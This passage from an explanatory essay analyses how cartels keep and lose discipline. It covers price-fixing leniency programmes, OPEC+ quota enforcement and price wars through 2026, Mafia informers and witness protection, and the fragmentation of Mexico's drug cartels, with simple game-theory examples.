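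All these figures come from price-fixing cartels that were caught. The true average duration could be shorter, because agreements that fell apart within a few months may never have attracted attention, or longer, if some undiscovered agreements ran for decades. Start dates are also uncertain, because the authorities record only what they can prove. In an industry with very few sellers, firms may not need to meet if they can manage tacit collusion, in which the expectation of retaliation keeps prices high without an explicit agreement. It is therefore unsafe to conclude that cheating is a minor problem just because it ended so few of the agreements in the sample.

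### Managers who know each other

Members of all 81 international agreements met face to face, although they could have exchanged their figures by phone. One possible reason is that people who fix prices have to rely on personal trust instead of the courts, as the criminologist Jelle Jaspers argues in *Cooperation against the law* (2020).

The vitamin producers, whom the European Commission fined €855 million in 2001, met at three levels. Top executives gathered once a year in luxury hotels to set what they called the budget. The managers below them set quotas and settled compensation, and regional managers met every quarter to discuss prices and volumes. A manager who meets his competitors this often can explain a bad quarter before they decide he has cheated, and he would have to face them if he did cheat. It is hard to tell whether managers like these keep to an agreement because they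 trust each other or because they want the future profits.

Jaspers also compared construction firms that rigged bids in Montréal and in the Netherlands under similar market conditions. In Montréal, the conspirators used violence to exclude others. The Dutch firms kept secret accounts of what they owed one another, much like the lysine producers' scorecards. So firms in a trade with many competitors don't always need gangsters to keep an agreement going.

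In April 2025 the European Commission fined 15 carmakers and their trade association, ACEA, about €458 million over an agreement on scrapped cars that had lasted more than 15 years. The carmakers had agreed not to pay the businesses that dismantle old cars, and not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled as a way of competing. ACEA organized many of their meetings. Mercedes-Benz also took part but paid no fine because it reported the others under a leniency programme, which waives or reduces the penalty for a firm that reports its own cartel. Without that report, statistics on cartels might never have included the agreement.

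## Can OPEC punish members that exceed their quotas?

OPEC's members are sovereign states acting openly, so they don't have to worry that one will report the others to the authorities. But they have no police to stop a member from exceeding its quota.

Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded OPEC in 1960, and it began assigning formal quotas in 1982. Since 2016 it has also made agreements with Russia, Kazakhstan and other producers in a wider group called OPEC+. OPEC+ produced about 46% of the world's crude oil in 2025, according to US Energy Information Administration figures reported in Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026). Decisions require consensus, so each country effectively has a veto. A member that dislikes its quota can block an agreement, ignore it or leave.

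### Why members fight over baselines

OPEC usually sets a country's quota by subtracting an agreed cut from its baseline, an official figure for how much the country could produce. Suppose Iraq's baseline is 4.9 million barrels a day and everyone agrees to cut 10%. Iraq may then produce 4.41 million. With a baseline of 5.2 million, it could produce 4.68 million, and at $60 a barrel the extra 270,000 barrels a day would bring in almost $6 billion a year. To produce that much with its original baseline, Iraq would have to persuade the whole group to cut about 4.5% instead of 10%, and the extra oil from other members would push down the price.

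Cuts may last only a few months, while a baseline can fix a country's share for years. Cuts also raise the price of the oil that members still sell. If one member gets a higher baseline, the others have to produce less or accept a lower price.

When quotas are based on capacity, a country can claim a larger quota by drilling wells that will then stand idle, and the more idle wells it has, the more tempted it is to use them. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) could pump about 4.2 million barrels a day in 2025 but produced only 3.4 million. In *The Real Politics Behind UAE’s OPEC Exit*, Atkinson (2026) recalls that the UAE's disagreement with Saudi Arabia became so severe in 2021 that OPEC+ had to adjourn a meeting. In 2024 OPEC+ raised the UAE's quota by 300,000 barrels a day.

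### Who counts the barrels?

A government that has exceeded its quota has a reason to under-report its output. OPEC therefore relies on outside firms and agencies, which it calls secondary sources, to estimate production from tanker movements, refinery purchases and industry contacts. Because supertankers are hard to hide, this is much better information than the firms Stigler described had about each other's secret discounts.

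Members can still dispute the estimates. In 2019, Atkinson, then at the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises oil-importing countries, noticed that the UAE seemed to be producing well above its quota. The UAE disputed the agency's figures. Estimates of its output differed even more in September 2026. MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026) gives OPEC's secondary-source figure as 3.92 million barrels a day and the IEA's as 4.4 million, a gap larger than most of the quota violations that members argue about.

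Such a gap could help a country deny a small violation, but it can't hide a large one for long. In the three episodes below, other producers knew who was refusing to cooperate, but they had to consider what it would cost to punish them.

### Saudi Arabia stops cutting, 1982–1986

Oil prices had risen so high by 1980 that customers used less oil and bought more of it from outside OPEC. *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* (Gately, 1986) reports that demand for OPEC's oil fell by nearly 40% between 1979 and 1982. To hold up the price, every member cut its output by at least 20% between 1979 and 1985, but Saudi Arabia cut by more than 60%. According to Jordan, an editor at the trade magazine World Oil, Saudi production fell from about 10 million barrels a day at the start of the 1980s to an average of 3.4 million in 1985. The Saudis complained for years that other members were ignoring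 their quotas, and warned that they would stop cutting their own output to compensate.

In the second half of 1985 Saudi Arabia carried out the threat. It began selling crude at a price tied to what the refined products sold for, which guaranteed refiners a profit and made its oil easy to sell. By mid-1986 OPEC's output had risen by about 4 million barrels a day, or 25%, and Saudi Arabia accounted for more than half of the increase. The price of oil fell from about $26 a barrel to about $12.

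The Saudis had so much idle capacity that they could punish other members while losing little revenue themselves. At 3.4 million barrels a day and $26 a barrel, they took in about $88 million a day. At $18 they could earn the same by selling 4.9 million barrels a day, which they could easily produce. A member already producing all it could would lose almost a third of its revenue. Gately found that Saudi revenue fell only slightly in early 1986, while OPEC's revenue as a whole fell sharply.

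This had a limit, because at $12 Saudi Arabia would have needed to sell 7.4 million barrels a day to break even, and selling that much would have lowered the price further. In Gately's simulations, Saudi Arabia and its neighbours earned about as much in 1986 at $18 as at $26, but almost 20% less at $10. By July they would have gained from cutting their output even if no other producer cut theirs.

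Compliance improved, at least briefly. Almost all of OPEC's members agreed in Geneva in August 1986 to cut production, and in 1987 the oil price recovered to around $18 a barrel. Gately thought the episode would also make future Saudi threats more credible. That mattered because most analysts in 1985 had not expected Saudi Arabia to take such a risk, and its partners may not have either. But members soon exceeded their quotas again. In July 1990 Iraq accused Kuwait and the UAE of overproducing, and two weeks later it invaded Kuwait. Iraq had other motives, including its debts to Kuwait, but disputes over OPEC quotas can carry a risk of war that few price-fixing firms face.

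The Saudis may have been targeting more than cheating by other members. Oil & Gas Journal's *The price of oil and OPEC* notes that some observers saw a price war against producers outside OPEC, who had taken many of its customers. Flooding the market would have served both purposes, so it is hard to tell which mattered more to the Saudis.

### The price war of 2020

At a meeting in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, Saudi Arabia asked OPEC+ to cut another 1.5 million barrels a day. Russia refused. Within days the Saudis offered customers large discounts and said they would supply 12.3 million barrels a day in April, up from about 9.7 million. Oil had cost about $50 a barrel just before the meeting. By late April the international benchmark, Brent, had fallen below $20, and for one day some traders in the United States paid buyers to take their oil.

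Russia had not exceeded a quota, so the price war was a way to force it back into negotiations rather than a punishment for cheating. On 12 April the group agreed to cut 9.7 million barrels a day, its largest cut ever, and both Russia and Saudi Arabia took a large share. The deal and the fairly good compliance that followed are weak evidence that the price war worked, because producers would have had to shut wells even without a deal. Lockdowns had reduced world oil demand by roughly a fifth that month, and storage tanks were filling up.

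The flood of oil hurt everyone who sold it, including American companies that had never promised to restrict their output. According to a commentary published before the agreement by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, such outsiders normally benefit from OPEC's cuts without sharing in them. By threatening to raise output, Saudi Arabia and Russia could give the United States a reason to join the cuts. American officials helped arrange the April deal, but no law required American companies to cut, and low prices caused most of the reduction in their output.

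### Sweating the cheats in 2025

By early 2025 OPEC+ was holding back 5.85 million barrels a day. Eight members, including Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq and Kazakhstan, had voluntarily cut 2.2 million of that, and planned to restore it from April in monthly steps of about 138,000 barrels a day. Kazakhstan had expanded its giant Tengiz field with Chevron and other foreign companies. In February it produced 300,000 barrels a day more than its quota, according to World Oil's *OPEC+ shocks market with plans to boost oil supply, driving down prices*. Iraq had also exceeded its quota for years.

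The eight responded by raising output by 411,000 barrels a day in May, three times the planned increase. They did the same in June and July. Delegates told reporters that Saudi Arabia wanted to discipline Kazakhstan and Iraq through the financial pressure of a price slump, which Fortune calls "sweating". gCaptain, a shipping news site, reported that the large increases would probably continue into the autumn unless the laggards improved their compliance. *OPEC+ to increase July supply by 411,000 bpd despite pushback from Russia* (MacDonald, El Wardany and colleagues, 2025) reported that Russia had reservations about the July increase but went along with it.

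Brent fell from $83 a barrel in mid-January to $65 in mid-May, according to S&P Global (2025), and briefly dropped below $60 in April. President Trump's tariffs caused part of the fall by raising fears of a recession. The Saudis had other reasons to pump more. They wanted to win back customers, and Trump had been calling for cheaper oil.

Punishing other members with a price war was more expensive for Saudi Arabia in 2025 than in 1985. In 2025 it was already producing about 9 million barrels a day. After a fall in the oil price from $83 to $65 a barrel, it would have needed to sell about 11.5 million barrels a day to earn the same revenue, which was nearly all it could produce. In 1985 it was using less than half its capacity, so it could gain far more from a price war.

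The results were mixed. In May 2025 the eight raised their output by only 154,000 barrels a day, because Iraq, the UAE and Russia were making up for earlier violations. Nairametrics (2025) reported that the eight were still almost 400,000 barrels a day over their combined quotas, mainly because of Kazakhstan. By November Iraq was producing about 170,000 barrels a day less than it was allowed, and Kazakhstan about 170,000 more, according to Argus, a firm that reports energy prices.

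Kazakhstan's behaviour shows a weakness of this punishment. Even after the price has fallen to $65, selling an extra 300,000 barrels a day brings in almost $20 million a day, so a country still does better by selling the oil than by leaving it in the ground. A low price deters cheating only if the cheat believes the price will recover when it stops, and Kazakhstan produces too little of the world's oil to be sure of that. Its foreign partners had also spent heavily on Tengiz and did not want to leave the new wells idle. Unlike the price wars in Green and Porter's model, which start when nobody has cheated, this one had a known culprit, but it lowered the income of honest members just as much.

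### Debts measured in barrels

OPEC+ has another penalty that falls only on the country that cheats. Since 2020 it has asked countries that exceed their quotas to make up for the excess by later producing that much less than their quotas. These "compensation" cuts serve the same purpose as the lysine producers' purchases from one another.

Argus' *Opec+ overproducers update compensation plans* (2025) reports that six countries had overproduced by a total of 4.779 million barrels a day between January 2024 and July 2025. That figure is the sum of 19 monthly excesses, which averaged 252,000 barrels a day. Over the whole period, the excess was roughly 145 million barrels of oil.

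Kazakhstan owed more than half of this and put off most of its cuts until 2026. Under the schedule OPEC published in September, it would produce just 10,000 to 35,000 barrels a day below its quota for the rest of 2025, then 100,000 below in January 2026, rising to 650,000 in June (Interfax, 2025). S&P Global had noted in April 2025 that members had not kept their earlier promises to compensate.

Kazakhstan's debt grew from 2.63 million in the September schedule to about 3.49 million in the schedule described in Interfax's *OPEC publishes new compensation schedules for four overproducing countries* (2026). Kazakhstan owed four fifths of the 4.33 million total for the four countries still in debt in February. The September schedule called for it to produce 550,000 barrels a day below its quota in May, but it produced about 270,000 above.

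Iraq did better, and its cuts in late 2025 show that compensation can work when a government wants to comply, or at least to avoid a quarrel with Saudi Arabia. But a member that owes cuts can keep asking for more time, and the others have nothing they can seize from it. Unlike a lysine producer, Kazakhstan could apparently count on the agreement to survive whether or not it made the cuts it owed.

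Compensation was also easier to promise while quotas were rising, because a country could "cut" by not using an increase it had just received. Argus calculated that the promised cuts, if made, would cancel out the increases planned for April and May 2025.

### Is OPEC a cartel at all?

OPEC's members exceed their quotas so often that the group may not be restricting production at all. The political scientist Jeff Colgan examined OPEC's record since 1982 and found that members as a group had exceeded their quotas 96% of the time, according to his summary for Good Authority, a political science website for general readers. The nine main producers were over by an average of 10%, or 1.8 million barrels a day, more than Libya produced in 2009.

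Colgan also used other tests of whether quotas affected output. Changes in the quotas explained less than 2% of the month-to-month changes in these nine countries' output. Countries that joined OPEC increased their production about as fast in the five years after joining as in the five years before. OPEC members used up their reserves more slowly than other producers, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once he allowed for factors such as oil wealth per person and the risks that investors faced. He concludes that OPEC is mainly a political club that gives its members prestige. In his data, membership is associated with receiving more foreign ambassadors.

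Griffin and Neilson (1994), in *The 1985-86 Oil Price Collapse and Afterwards*, interpreted the evidence from 1983 to 1990 differently. They found that Saudi Arabia at first adjusted its output to support the price. It stopped in the summer of 1985, when its profits fell below what it could expect if every country produced the amount that suited it best. From then on it seems to have played tit for tat, producing more when others cheated too much and less when they complied.

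The two accounts can be reconciled. Griffin and Neilson say that the Saudis punished *excessive* cheating. If the Saudis tolerated a little, members would be slightly over their quotas almost all the time, as Colgan found, but might still produce less than they would without an agreement. Frequent violations are therefore weak evidence that OPEC is not a cartel.

Colgan's comparison with countries outside OPEC is a better test because it asks whether members hold back at all. But many of the countries with the most oil per person are OPEC members on the Persian Gulf, so it is hard to separate the effect of membership from the effect of being rich in oil. A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't prove that membership has no effect. In his reply to a critique by Levi, in *Is OPEC a Paper Tiger?*, Colgan argued that there is no good evidence that OPEC is a cartel, which is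 easier to defend than a claim that it never restricts output.

Economists who think OPEC matters often test whether its members raise and lower their output together. Colgan objects that the members might all be reacting to the same change in demand. In a study of 2000 to 2012, Ibrahim found that members cheated mainly when they had spare capacity, and that their cheating had no significant direct effect on world prices. The first finding fits Kazakhstan and the UAE well. The second could mean that quotas hardly matter, or that traders expected the cheating and prices already reflected it.

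Saudi Arabia has restricted its output on a large scale, and in 1985 it retaliated against members that would not restrict theirs. OPEC members have therefore colluded at times, with Saudi Arabia and a few neighbours making much of the reduction. It is less clear that the quotas made the other members produce much less than they would have anyway. A change in Saudi policy has moved the oil price a long way, so the Cato Institute (2023), a libertarian think tank, seems to go too far in arguing that American policymakers have little reason to worry about OPEC's production decisions.

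### Leaving in the middle of a war

Angola left OPEC at the end of 2023 after a dispute over its quota. The UAE left both OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026, after 59 years in OPEC. It wanted to expand production quickly, and Atkinson adds that it had fallen out with Saudi Arabia over the wars in Sudan and Yemen. A government has little reason to leave over a quota that doesn't restrain it, so the UAE's departure suggests that its quota was restraining production, although the political quarrel might have been reason enough to leave.

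By September the UAE was producing about 470,000 barrels a day more than its May quota would have allowed, or about 950,000 more on the IEA's higher estimate. The UAE's state oil company rejected the data but gave no figures of its own. MarineLink quotes two analysts who disagree about the cause. Rahul Choudhary of Rystad Energy thought leaving OPEC had clearly helped. Richard Bronze of Energy Aspects attributed the increase mainly to the UAE's willingness to take risks to restart exports before its neighbours did.

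It had to take risks because of the American and Israeli war with Iran, which began at the end of February. The fighting largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and only Saudi Arabia and the UAE could send much oil another way. Petroleum Economist estimated what OPEC+ members produced in May:

| Country | Output in May 2026 (million barrels a day) | Quota |
|---|---|---|
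| Saudi Arabia | 6.60 | 10.23 |
| Iraq | 1.40 | 4.33 |
| Kuwait | 0.59 | 2.61 |
| Kazakhstan | 1.86 | 1.59 |

By the usual measure, the OPEC countries with quotas had a compliance rate of 142%, because they produced far less than they were allowed. Petroleum Economist rightly calls this misleading. Iraq could not export its oil, so its low output doesn't show whether it would keep a promise. Kazakhstan, which doesn't ship its oil through the Gulf, kept exceeding its quota.

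The war also protected countries from punishment for exceeding their quotas or leaving OPEC. Saudi Arabia can't flood the market while much of its own oil is stuck, and high prices have benefited anyone who could export. The effect of the UAE's departure on discipline can't be tested fairly until the Gulf producers can choose how much to sell.

OPEC+ had hoped to settle the next round of quotas before then. It hired the American consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton to assess how much each member could sustainably produce, and planned to base the 2027 quotas on the results. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that the consultants put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, and that both Iraq and Kazakhstan called their assessments too low. Iraq claims a capacity of 5.2 million, according to Hürriyet Daily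 News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* (2026). Its reported request for a quota of 5.9 million exceeds even that claim, and looks like an opening bid.

An outside assessment can identify exaggerated claims, but members can still reject its findings. At the meeting on 29 November 2026, the group postponed the decision until June 2027, with further talks with the consultants due by the end of March. Al-Monitor's *Iraq leans toward OPEC suspension after capacity review dispute* (2026) cites a senior Iraqi official who said that Baghdad was leaning towards suspending its membership. Iraq's oil ministry denied this, as it had denied reports in June that the country might leave. The threat is useful to Iraq even if it never acts on it, because the UAE's recent departure showed that a large producer can leave.

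OPEC+ has kept its existing quotas for the first three months of 2027. Waters, in *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas*, cites Rystad's estimate that the quotas total 34.45 million barrels a day for the 17 countries that have them, while buyers will want only 28.5 million from those countries. The members could all obey their quotas and still produce far more than they can sell at today's prices.

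## What makes members inform on the others?

Prosecutors can offer a mafioso or a price-fixing manager a shorter sentence, a new identity or cash in exchange for information, whereas a government that leaves OPEC has few secrets to offer. Informing is harder to deter than ordinary cheating because an informer has already given up the future profits that the others could take away.

### Why mafiosi kept silent

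The Mafia's code of silence, *omertà*, forbids members to help the authorities, even against an enemy, and the penalty for breaking it is death. In 1973 Leonardo Vitale, a Palermo mafioso, went to the police, confessed to murder, described the organization and named Riina. The courts judged him mentally ill, and almost all the men he had accused went free. Gunmen shot him in 1984, a few months after his release.

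Mafia families also reward silence. They pay for lawyers and give prisoners' relatives a regular allowance. If a prisoner talks at any point in his sentence, the payments stop, so the allowance works like the instalments that Schelling recommended to people who don't trust each other. Families find the allowance hardest to keep up after mass arrests, when more households need money and fewer men are free to earn it.

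The shame of informing can outlast the informer. Rita Atria was 17 when she began telling the judge Paolo Borsellino about the mafiosi of her Sicilian home town, who had killed her father and brother. She killed herself a week after Borsellino's murder in 1992. Her mother later struck Atria's gravestone with a hammer.

### What long sentences and protection did

Suppose a mafioso has 30 years left to live and faces four in prison. If he stays silent, he will have 26 years of freedom. If he talks, prosecutors will drop the charges, but he thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the Mafia will kill him soon afterwards. He can then expect only 22.5 years of freedom on average, so he stays silent.

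If he instead faces 25 years, or five if he testifies, he will have five years of freedom if he stays silent and an average of 18.75 if he talks, assuming the same risk of being killed. Protection can matter as much as the sentence. If it lowers the risk of being killed to one in twenty, even the man facing four years can expect 28.5 years of freedom by talking, though he will have to live under another name and away from his friends.

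A 1970 law in the United States made informing safer and gave members more reason to do it. It allowed the government to relocate and support endangered witnesses, which led to the witness protection programme. It also contained the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, or RICO. Prosecutors had struggled to convict bosses, who seldom carried out crimes themselves. RICO made it a crime to take part in running an organization through a pattern of racketeering, which requires at least two crimes from a long list. Each count carries up to 20 years in prison, or life if one of the underlying crimes carries a life sentence. A low-ranking member who might once have expected a few years for a single offence now had good reason to bargain, and his knowledge of the organization was more useful to prosecutors.

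### Buscetta talks

Italy had no witness protection program when Tommaso Buscetta started to talk in July 1984. Brazil had just extradited him, and he had swallowed strychnine to try to avoid going home. Over the following weeks he explained the Mafia to Giovanni Falcone.

Tommaso Buscetta's rivals had already killed many of his relatives, although he had kept silent. A threat deters people only if they can stay safe by obeying it, and Salvatore Riina's faction, the Corleonesi, had shown its enemies that obedience would not protect them. Similarly, Joseph Valachi began talking to American investigators in 1962 after he became convinced that his own boss wanted him dead. Buscetta said that the Corleonesi had betrayed Cosa Nostra and he had not. He may have believed this, but revenge and fear would have led him to inform anyway.

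Buscetta told Falcone what members called the organization, how they admitted recruits and how the families fitted together. The most damaging part of his account was that the commission had to approve every important killing, a rule meant to restrain violence. If this was true, prosecutors could hold the commission's members responsible for murders they had not carried out themselves.

The trial opened in February 1986 in a fortified courtroom beside Palermo's main prison, with about 475 defendants. In December 1987 the court convicted roughly 340 of them and imposed 19 life sentences, including one on Riina, who was still in hiding. The others received a total of 2,665 years. An appeal court later weakened the argument about the commission's responsibility, but Italy's highest court restored it in January 1992. Within six months the Mafia had murdered both Falcone and Borsellino.

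New York's prosecutors used the American Commission in a similar way. In February 1985 they charged leaders of all five families under RICO, treating the Commission as the criminal organization. Rudolph Giuliani, then the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, said he got the idea from Joseph Bonanno's memoirs. Much of the evidence came from hidden microphones, which had recorded mafiosi discussing their cut of the concrete trade. But Angelo Lonardo, a former leader of the Cleveland family who had begun cooperating after receiving a life sentence, explained to the jury how the Commission worked. In November 1986 the jury convicted all eight men on trial, including three bosses, and seven of them received 100-year sentences.

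Italy passed its own law on collaborators of justice in 1991. It offered them and their relatives protection and an income, and another measure allowed courts to replace a life term with 12 to 20 years. Mafiosi who refused to cooperate lost most chances of early release, and after Falcone's murder the government put many bosses in strict isolation. By 1996 Italy was protecting more than 1,200 collaborators. Many Italians were angry that murderers were receiving light sentences, and some collaborators seemed to remember important facts only years later. In 2001 Parliament gave collaborators six months to disclose what they knew, and required them to serve at least a quarter of their sentence, or ten years of a life term, before receiving prison benefits.

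### The race to report

Leniency programmes offer firms a similar bargain, but usually only the first to report gets full immunity. In 1993 the US Justice Department extended its programme to firms that came forward after an investigation had begun, but it still granted amnesty to only one firm in each price-fixing cartel.

Suppose two firms have fixed prices. If both stay silent, each gains 10. If only one reports, it pays no fine but loses the profits from price-fixing, so it gets 0, and the other loses 100. If both report, only the first avoids the fine. Each has an even chance of being first, so each can expect to lose 50.

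| | The other stays silent | The other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 10 | −100 |
| Report | 0 | −50 |

Let p be the chance that the other firm reports. Staying silent is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. Reporting is worth −50p. Reporting is therefore better when

−50p > 10 − 110p, or p > 1/6.

If the chance that its partner will report is p = 0.1, a firm loses 1 on average by staying silent and 5 by reporting. At p = 0.2, it loses 12 by staying silent and 10 by reporting. So a firm that is happy with the agreement and 80% sure of its partner should still report. The partner can work this out too and should report first if it suspects that the firm is getting nervous, so distrust alone can end an agreement that both wanted to keep.

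Without a leniency programme, a firm that reported would pay the fine of 100 along with its partner, so it would have no reason to report. Larger fines increase the pressure to report first. Raising the fine from 100 to 200 lowers the threshold from one in six to one in eleven.

### Did leniency work?

Nobody can count the price-fixing cartels that remain secret, so economists have to infer the effect of leniency from the ones that authorities discover. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used every American indictment and similar charge over a 20-year span. According to *The EU Leniency Programme and Recidivism* (2014), he found that discoveries rose around the time of the leniency reform and then returned to their earlier level. We would expect this pattern if leniency first exposed existing agreements and then discouraged new ones. The later fall could also mean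 that firms learned to hide better, although Miller considers his results consistent with both better detection and more deterrence.

The duration of agreements offers limited evidence on the effect of leniency programmes. *25 Years of Leniency Programs* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of decisions by the European and Spanish authorities. Agreements that began before a leniency programme and ended after it had lasted unusually long, perhaps because weaker ones collapsed as soon as the programme began and were never discovered. Agreements formed under a programme were shorter than those that began and ended before it, which is hard to explain by better hiding alone.

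Real firms apply more slowly than the two in the example. Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, examined 338 applications to the European Commission and found that firms filed 54% of them after an investigation had opened. The average gap between applications in the same case was about 32 weeks. Zhou also cites an estimate that 80% to 90% of applications in the United States came after an investigation had begun.

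These figures understate how useful leniency is, because one early confession can open a case and several late ones may follow. Of the 89 cases that Borrell and colleagues counted, the European Commission began 60 after a leniency application. The terms of leniency also matter. In 2002 the Commission began guaranteeing full immunity to the first firm to provide evidence before an investigation. Until then, it had received such an early application in only 24% of the price-fixing cartels it detected. Zhou reports that the share nearly tripled afterwards.

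He also found that a raid made firms apply faster in other markets where one of the raided firms was also fixing prices, but not in the raided market itself. A company that knows its partner is under investigation elsewhere has good reason to raise its estimate of p.

### Confessing to a dead agreement

A more serious objection is that firms mostly report agreements that have already ended. Sokol, in *Delays in Leniency Application*, describes research by Dennis Gärtner and Jun Zhou showing that firms in Europe often applied long after their agreement had collapsed. The lawyers Jaspers interviewed in the Netherlands said that companies preparing for a merger or sale look through their past and report old offences so that the new owner won't have to pay for them. Alventosa, Ordóñez-de-Haro and Rodero Cosano (2025), in *Cartel dynamics and Leniency policy*, model firms that report themselves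 to start again with a clean record.

Jaspers also spoke to 11 executives and directors who had been involved in price-fixing or similar agreements. Seven decided against applying for leniency. Of the four who applied, two did so mainly to hurt their former partners, after the agreement had ended or they had stopped keeping to it. Some businesspeople regarded reporting as betrayal, and one company lawyer expected competitors to treat his firm "like dirt" afterwards. They didn't risk being killed, as Mafia informers do, but the shame was similar. The sample is too small to show how common such feelings are, and it includes only people who agreed to an interview.

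The objection is partly right, since a programme that only exposes agreements that have already ended doesn't free any customers from high prices. But the prospect of a late confession can still deter a firm from fixing prices, because its partner may be sold in ten years to an owner who wants to confess.

### Fewer applications, and a new kind of informer

*The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (OECD, 2023) reports that leniency applications in the OECD's mostly rich member countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. They recovered to 383 in 2023, the most since 2016 (OECD, 2025), and then fell by 20% in 2024. In a wider group of countries that excludes the United States, applications in 2024 were about 37% below their 2015 level, calculated by combining the yearly changes the OECD has published.

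The pandemic explains only some of this, because by the same calculation applications had already fallen by about a third before 2020. The OECD lists several other possible causes. Programmes may have worked through a backlog of old cases, or may have deterred new ones. Authorities that came to rely on confessions may have neglected their own detective work, leaving firms with less to fear. Price-fixing cartels have also become more complex, which makes cooperating with the authorities more expensive.

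Many lawyers blame the fall in applications on lawsuits by customers, because immunity from fines doesn't protect a firm from paying damages. Suppose customers can claim 40 from each firm once the price-fixing comes to light. A firm that is reported by the other now loses 140, a firm that reports alone loses 40, and if both report, each loses 90 on average. The threshold for reporting rises from one in six to one in two. Jaspers's interviewees said damages could reach four or five times the fine. But Competition Policy International (2022) points out that applications also fell steeply in the United States, where such lawsuits had been common long before then, so lawsuits can't easily explain the whole decline.

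JD Supra's *No Blankets Allowed* reports that the European Commission has rejected the idea of freeing the first applicant from damages, on the grounds that it could discourage later applicants whose evidence also helps to build a case.

The United States has instead started paying individuals to inform. In January 2026 it paid $1 million to a whistleblower whose information led to a case against EBLOCK, an online used-car auction company. EBLOCK had bought a smaller company whose staff were rigging bids, and did not promptly stop them. It agreed to a fine of $3.28 million. According to the US Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*, rewards can be 15% to 30% of the money collected, and the race to report is now faster for companies.

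The earlier example shows why this could be true. Suppose 20 people at the other firm know about the price-fixing, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it this year. The chance that at least one of them will is about 18%, just above one in six, so the firm should report even if it trusts the other firm's management completely. JD Supra's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement* also suggests that fear of whistleblowers may push companies to apply for leniency, though one award is too little evidence to show that it has.

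### When informers lie

People who can gain their freedom by informing on others have a reason to embellish their accounts. Dutch lawyers told Jaspers about "over-confession", in which a firm exaggerates an offence because the competition authority grants leniency only when the offence is clear. They had also seen leniency applications in the same case contradict each other.

Innocent people have lost years of their lives because of lies about mafia crimes. In 1983 Italian police arrested Enzo Tortora, a popular television presenter, after members of the camorra accused him of dealing drugs for them. A court sentenced him to ten years in 1985, but an appeal court cleared him the following year. Buscetta was far more reliable, but he refused to discuss the Mafia's links with national politicians until after Falcone's death.

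Italian judges may not convict on a collaborator's word without other evidence to support it. This rule protects defendants less when the supporting evidence is a second collaborator who has heard the first one's story, or when the police want the story to be true. Vincenzo Scarantino, a petty criminal from Palermo, falsely confessed to a part in Borsellino's murder and accused others. He withdrew his story more than once and said that investigators had pressed him to lie, but courts still sentenced several of the men he had named to life in prison. They stayed there until Gaspare Spatuzza, a mafioso, began cooperating in 2008 and admitted that he had stolen the car used for the bomb.

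## Why did Mexico's drug cartels split?

Suspicion of informing has helped break up Mexico's drug cartels too, but most of their agreements failed after whoever had enforced them was gone. Mexican traffickers agree on territory rather than fixing the price of drugs. Whoever holds a *plaza*, such as a border crossing or a port, moves his own drugs through it and charges other traffickers to use it, so his neighbours always stand to gain by taking it.

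### Routes without a boss

In the early 1980s the biggest traffickers in western Mexico worked together in the Guadalajara cartel. Its leader, Miguel Ángel Félix Gallardo, was a former policeman who handled relations with Colombian suppliers and Mexican officials. A partner who cheated him could lose both his supply of cocaine and his protection from arrest. In 1985 the cartel murdered Enrique Camarena, an American drug agent, and Mexico began arresting the cartel's leaders under pressure from the US government.

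Félix Gallardo went to prison in April 1989, and his associates ended up with separate routes. The Arellano Félix family held Tijuana, another group held Ciudad Juárez, and Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán worked from Sinaloa with his partners. In the usual story Félix Gallardo divided the routes himself, though he later wrote that a police commander had done it. Either way, he could do little from prison to punish anyone who took another man's route. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Criminal Violence in Mexico* adds that the groups began fighting over territory as the trade grew. By 1992 Guzmán and the Arellano Félix brothers were at war, and the next year a shoot-out at Guadalajara airport killed a cardinal.

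Amado Carrillo Fuentes, who ran the Juárez group, restored some order. His "federation" kept most of the factions from fighting one another for a time, according to InSight Crime, a research and news organization that covers crime in Latin America. He died in July 1997 after plastic surgery, and many of his associates, including Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada and the Beltrán Leyva brothers, struck out on their own.

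### When officials kept the peace

Until 2000, government officials also acted as enforcers among traffickers. One party, the PRI, had held the presidency since 1929. Traffickers paid PRI officials and the police to ignore their business, but the officials could arrest a trafficker who attacked his rivals or caused a public scandal. East Idaho News' *Mexican Government's War on Drugs Tied to Increase in Homicides* reports the political scientist Beatriz Magaloni's view that national politicians loosely controlled all the cartels in the early 1990s. Becoming an influential trafficker also cost much more then.

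Competitive elections made this protection unreliable. A trafficker might have bribed the governor, but the mayor and the federal police could now answer to another party or to rival traffickers. *Hobbes on Drugs* (Osorio 2013) uses a game-theoretic model to argue that democratization eroded peaceful arrangements between officials and criminals and gave the authorities reason to fight crime. *How Government Structure Encourages Criminal Violence* (Rios Contreras 2012) also traces the behaviour of criminal organizations to the incentives that political institutions create.

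The timing fits only loosely, because the opposition won the presidency in 2000 but Mexico's murder rate kept falling until 2007, then roughly tripled in four years. Agreements probably survived the loss of the officials at first, but then depended on the traffickers' own bosses. In December 2006 President Felipe Calderón sent the army after the cartels and began removing those bosses.

### The breaks of 2008 and 2010

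By then Guzmán, Zambada and the Beltrán Leyva brothers were sharing routes, gunmen and bribed officials in a new alliance, also called the Federation. Many of them came from the same part of Sinaloa, and some of their families had intermarried. Unlike the American Mafia, they had no standing commission to hear a complaint against a partner.

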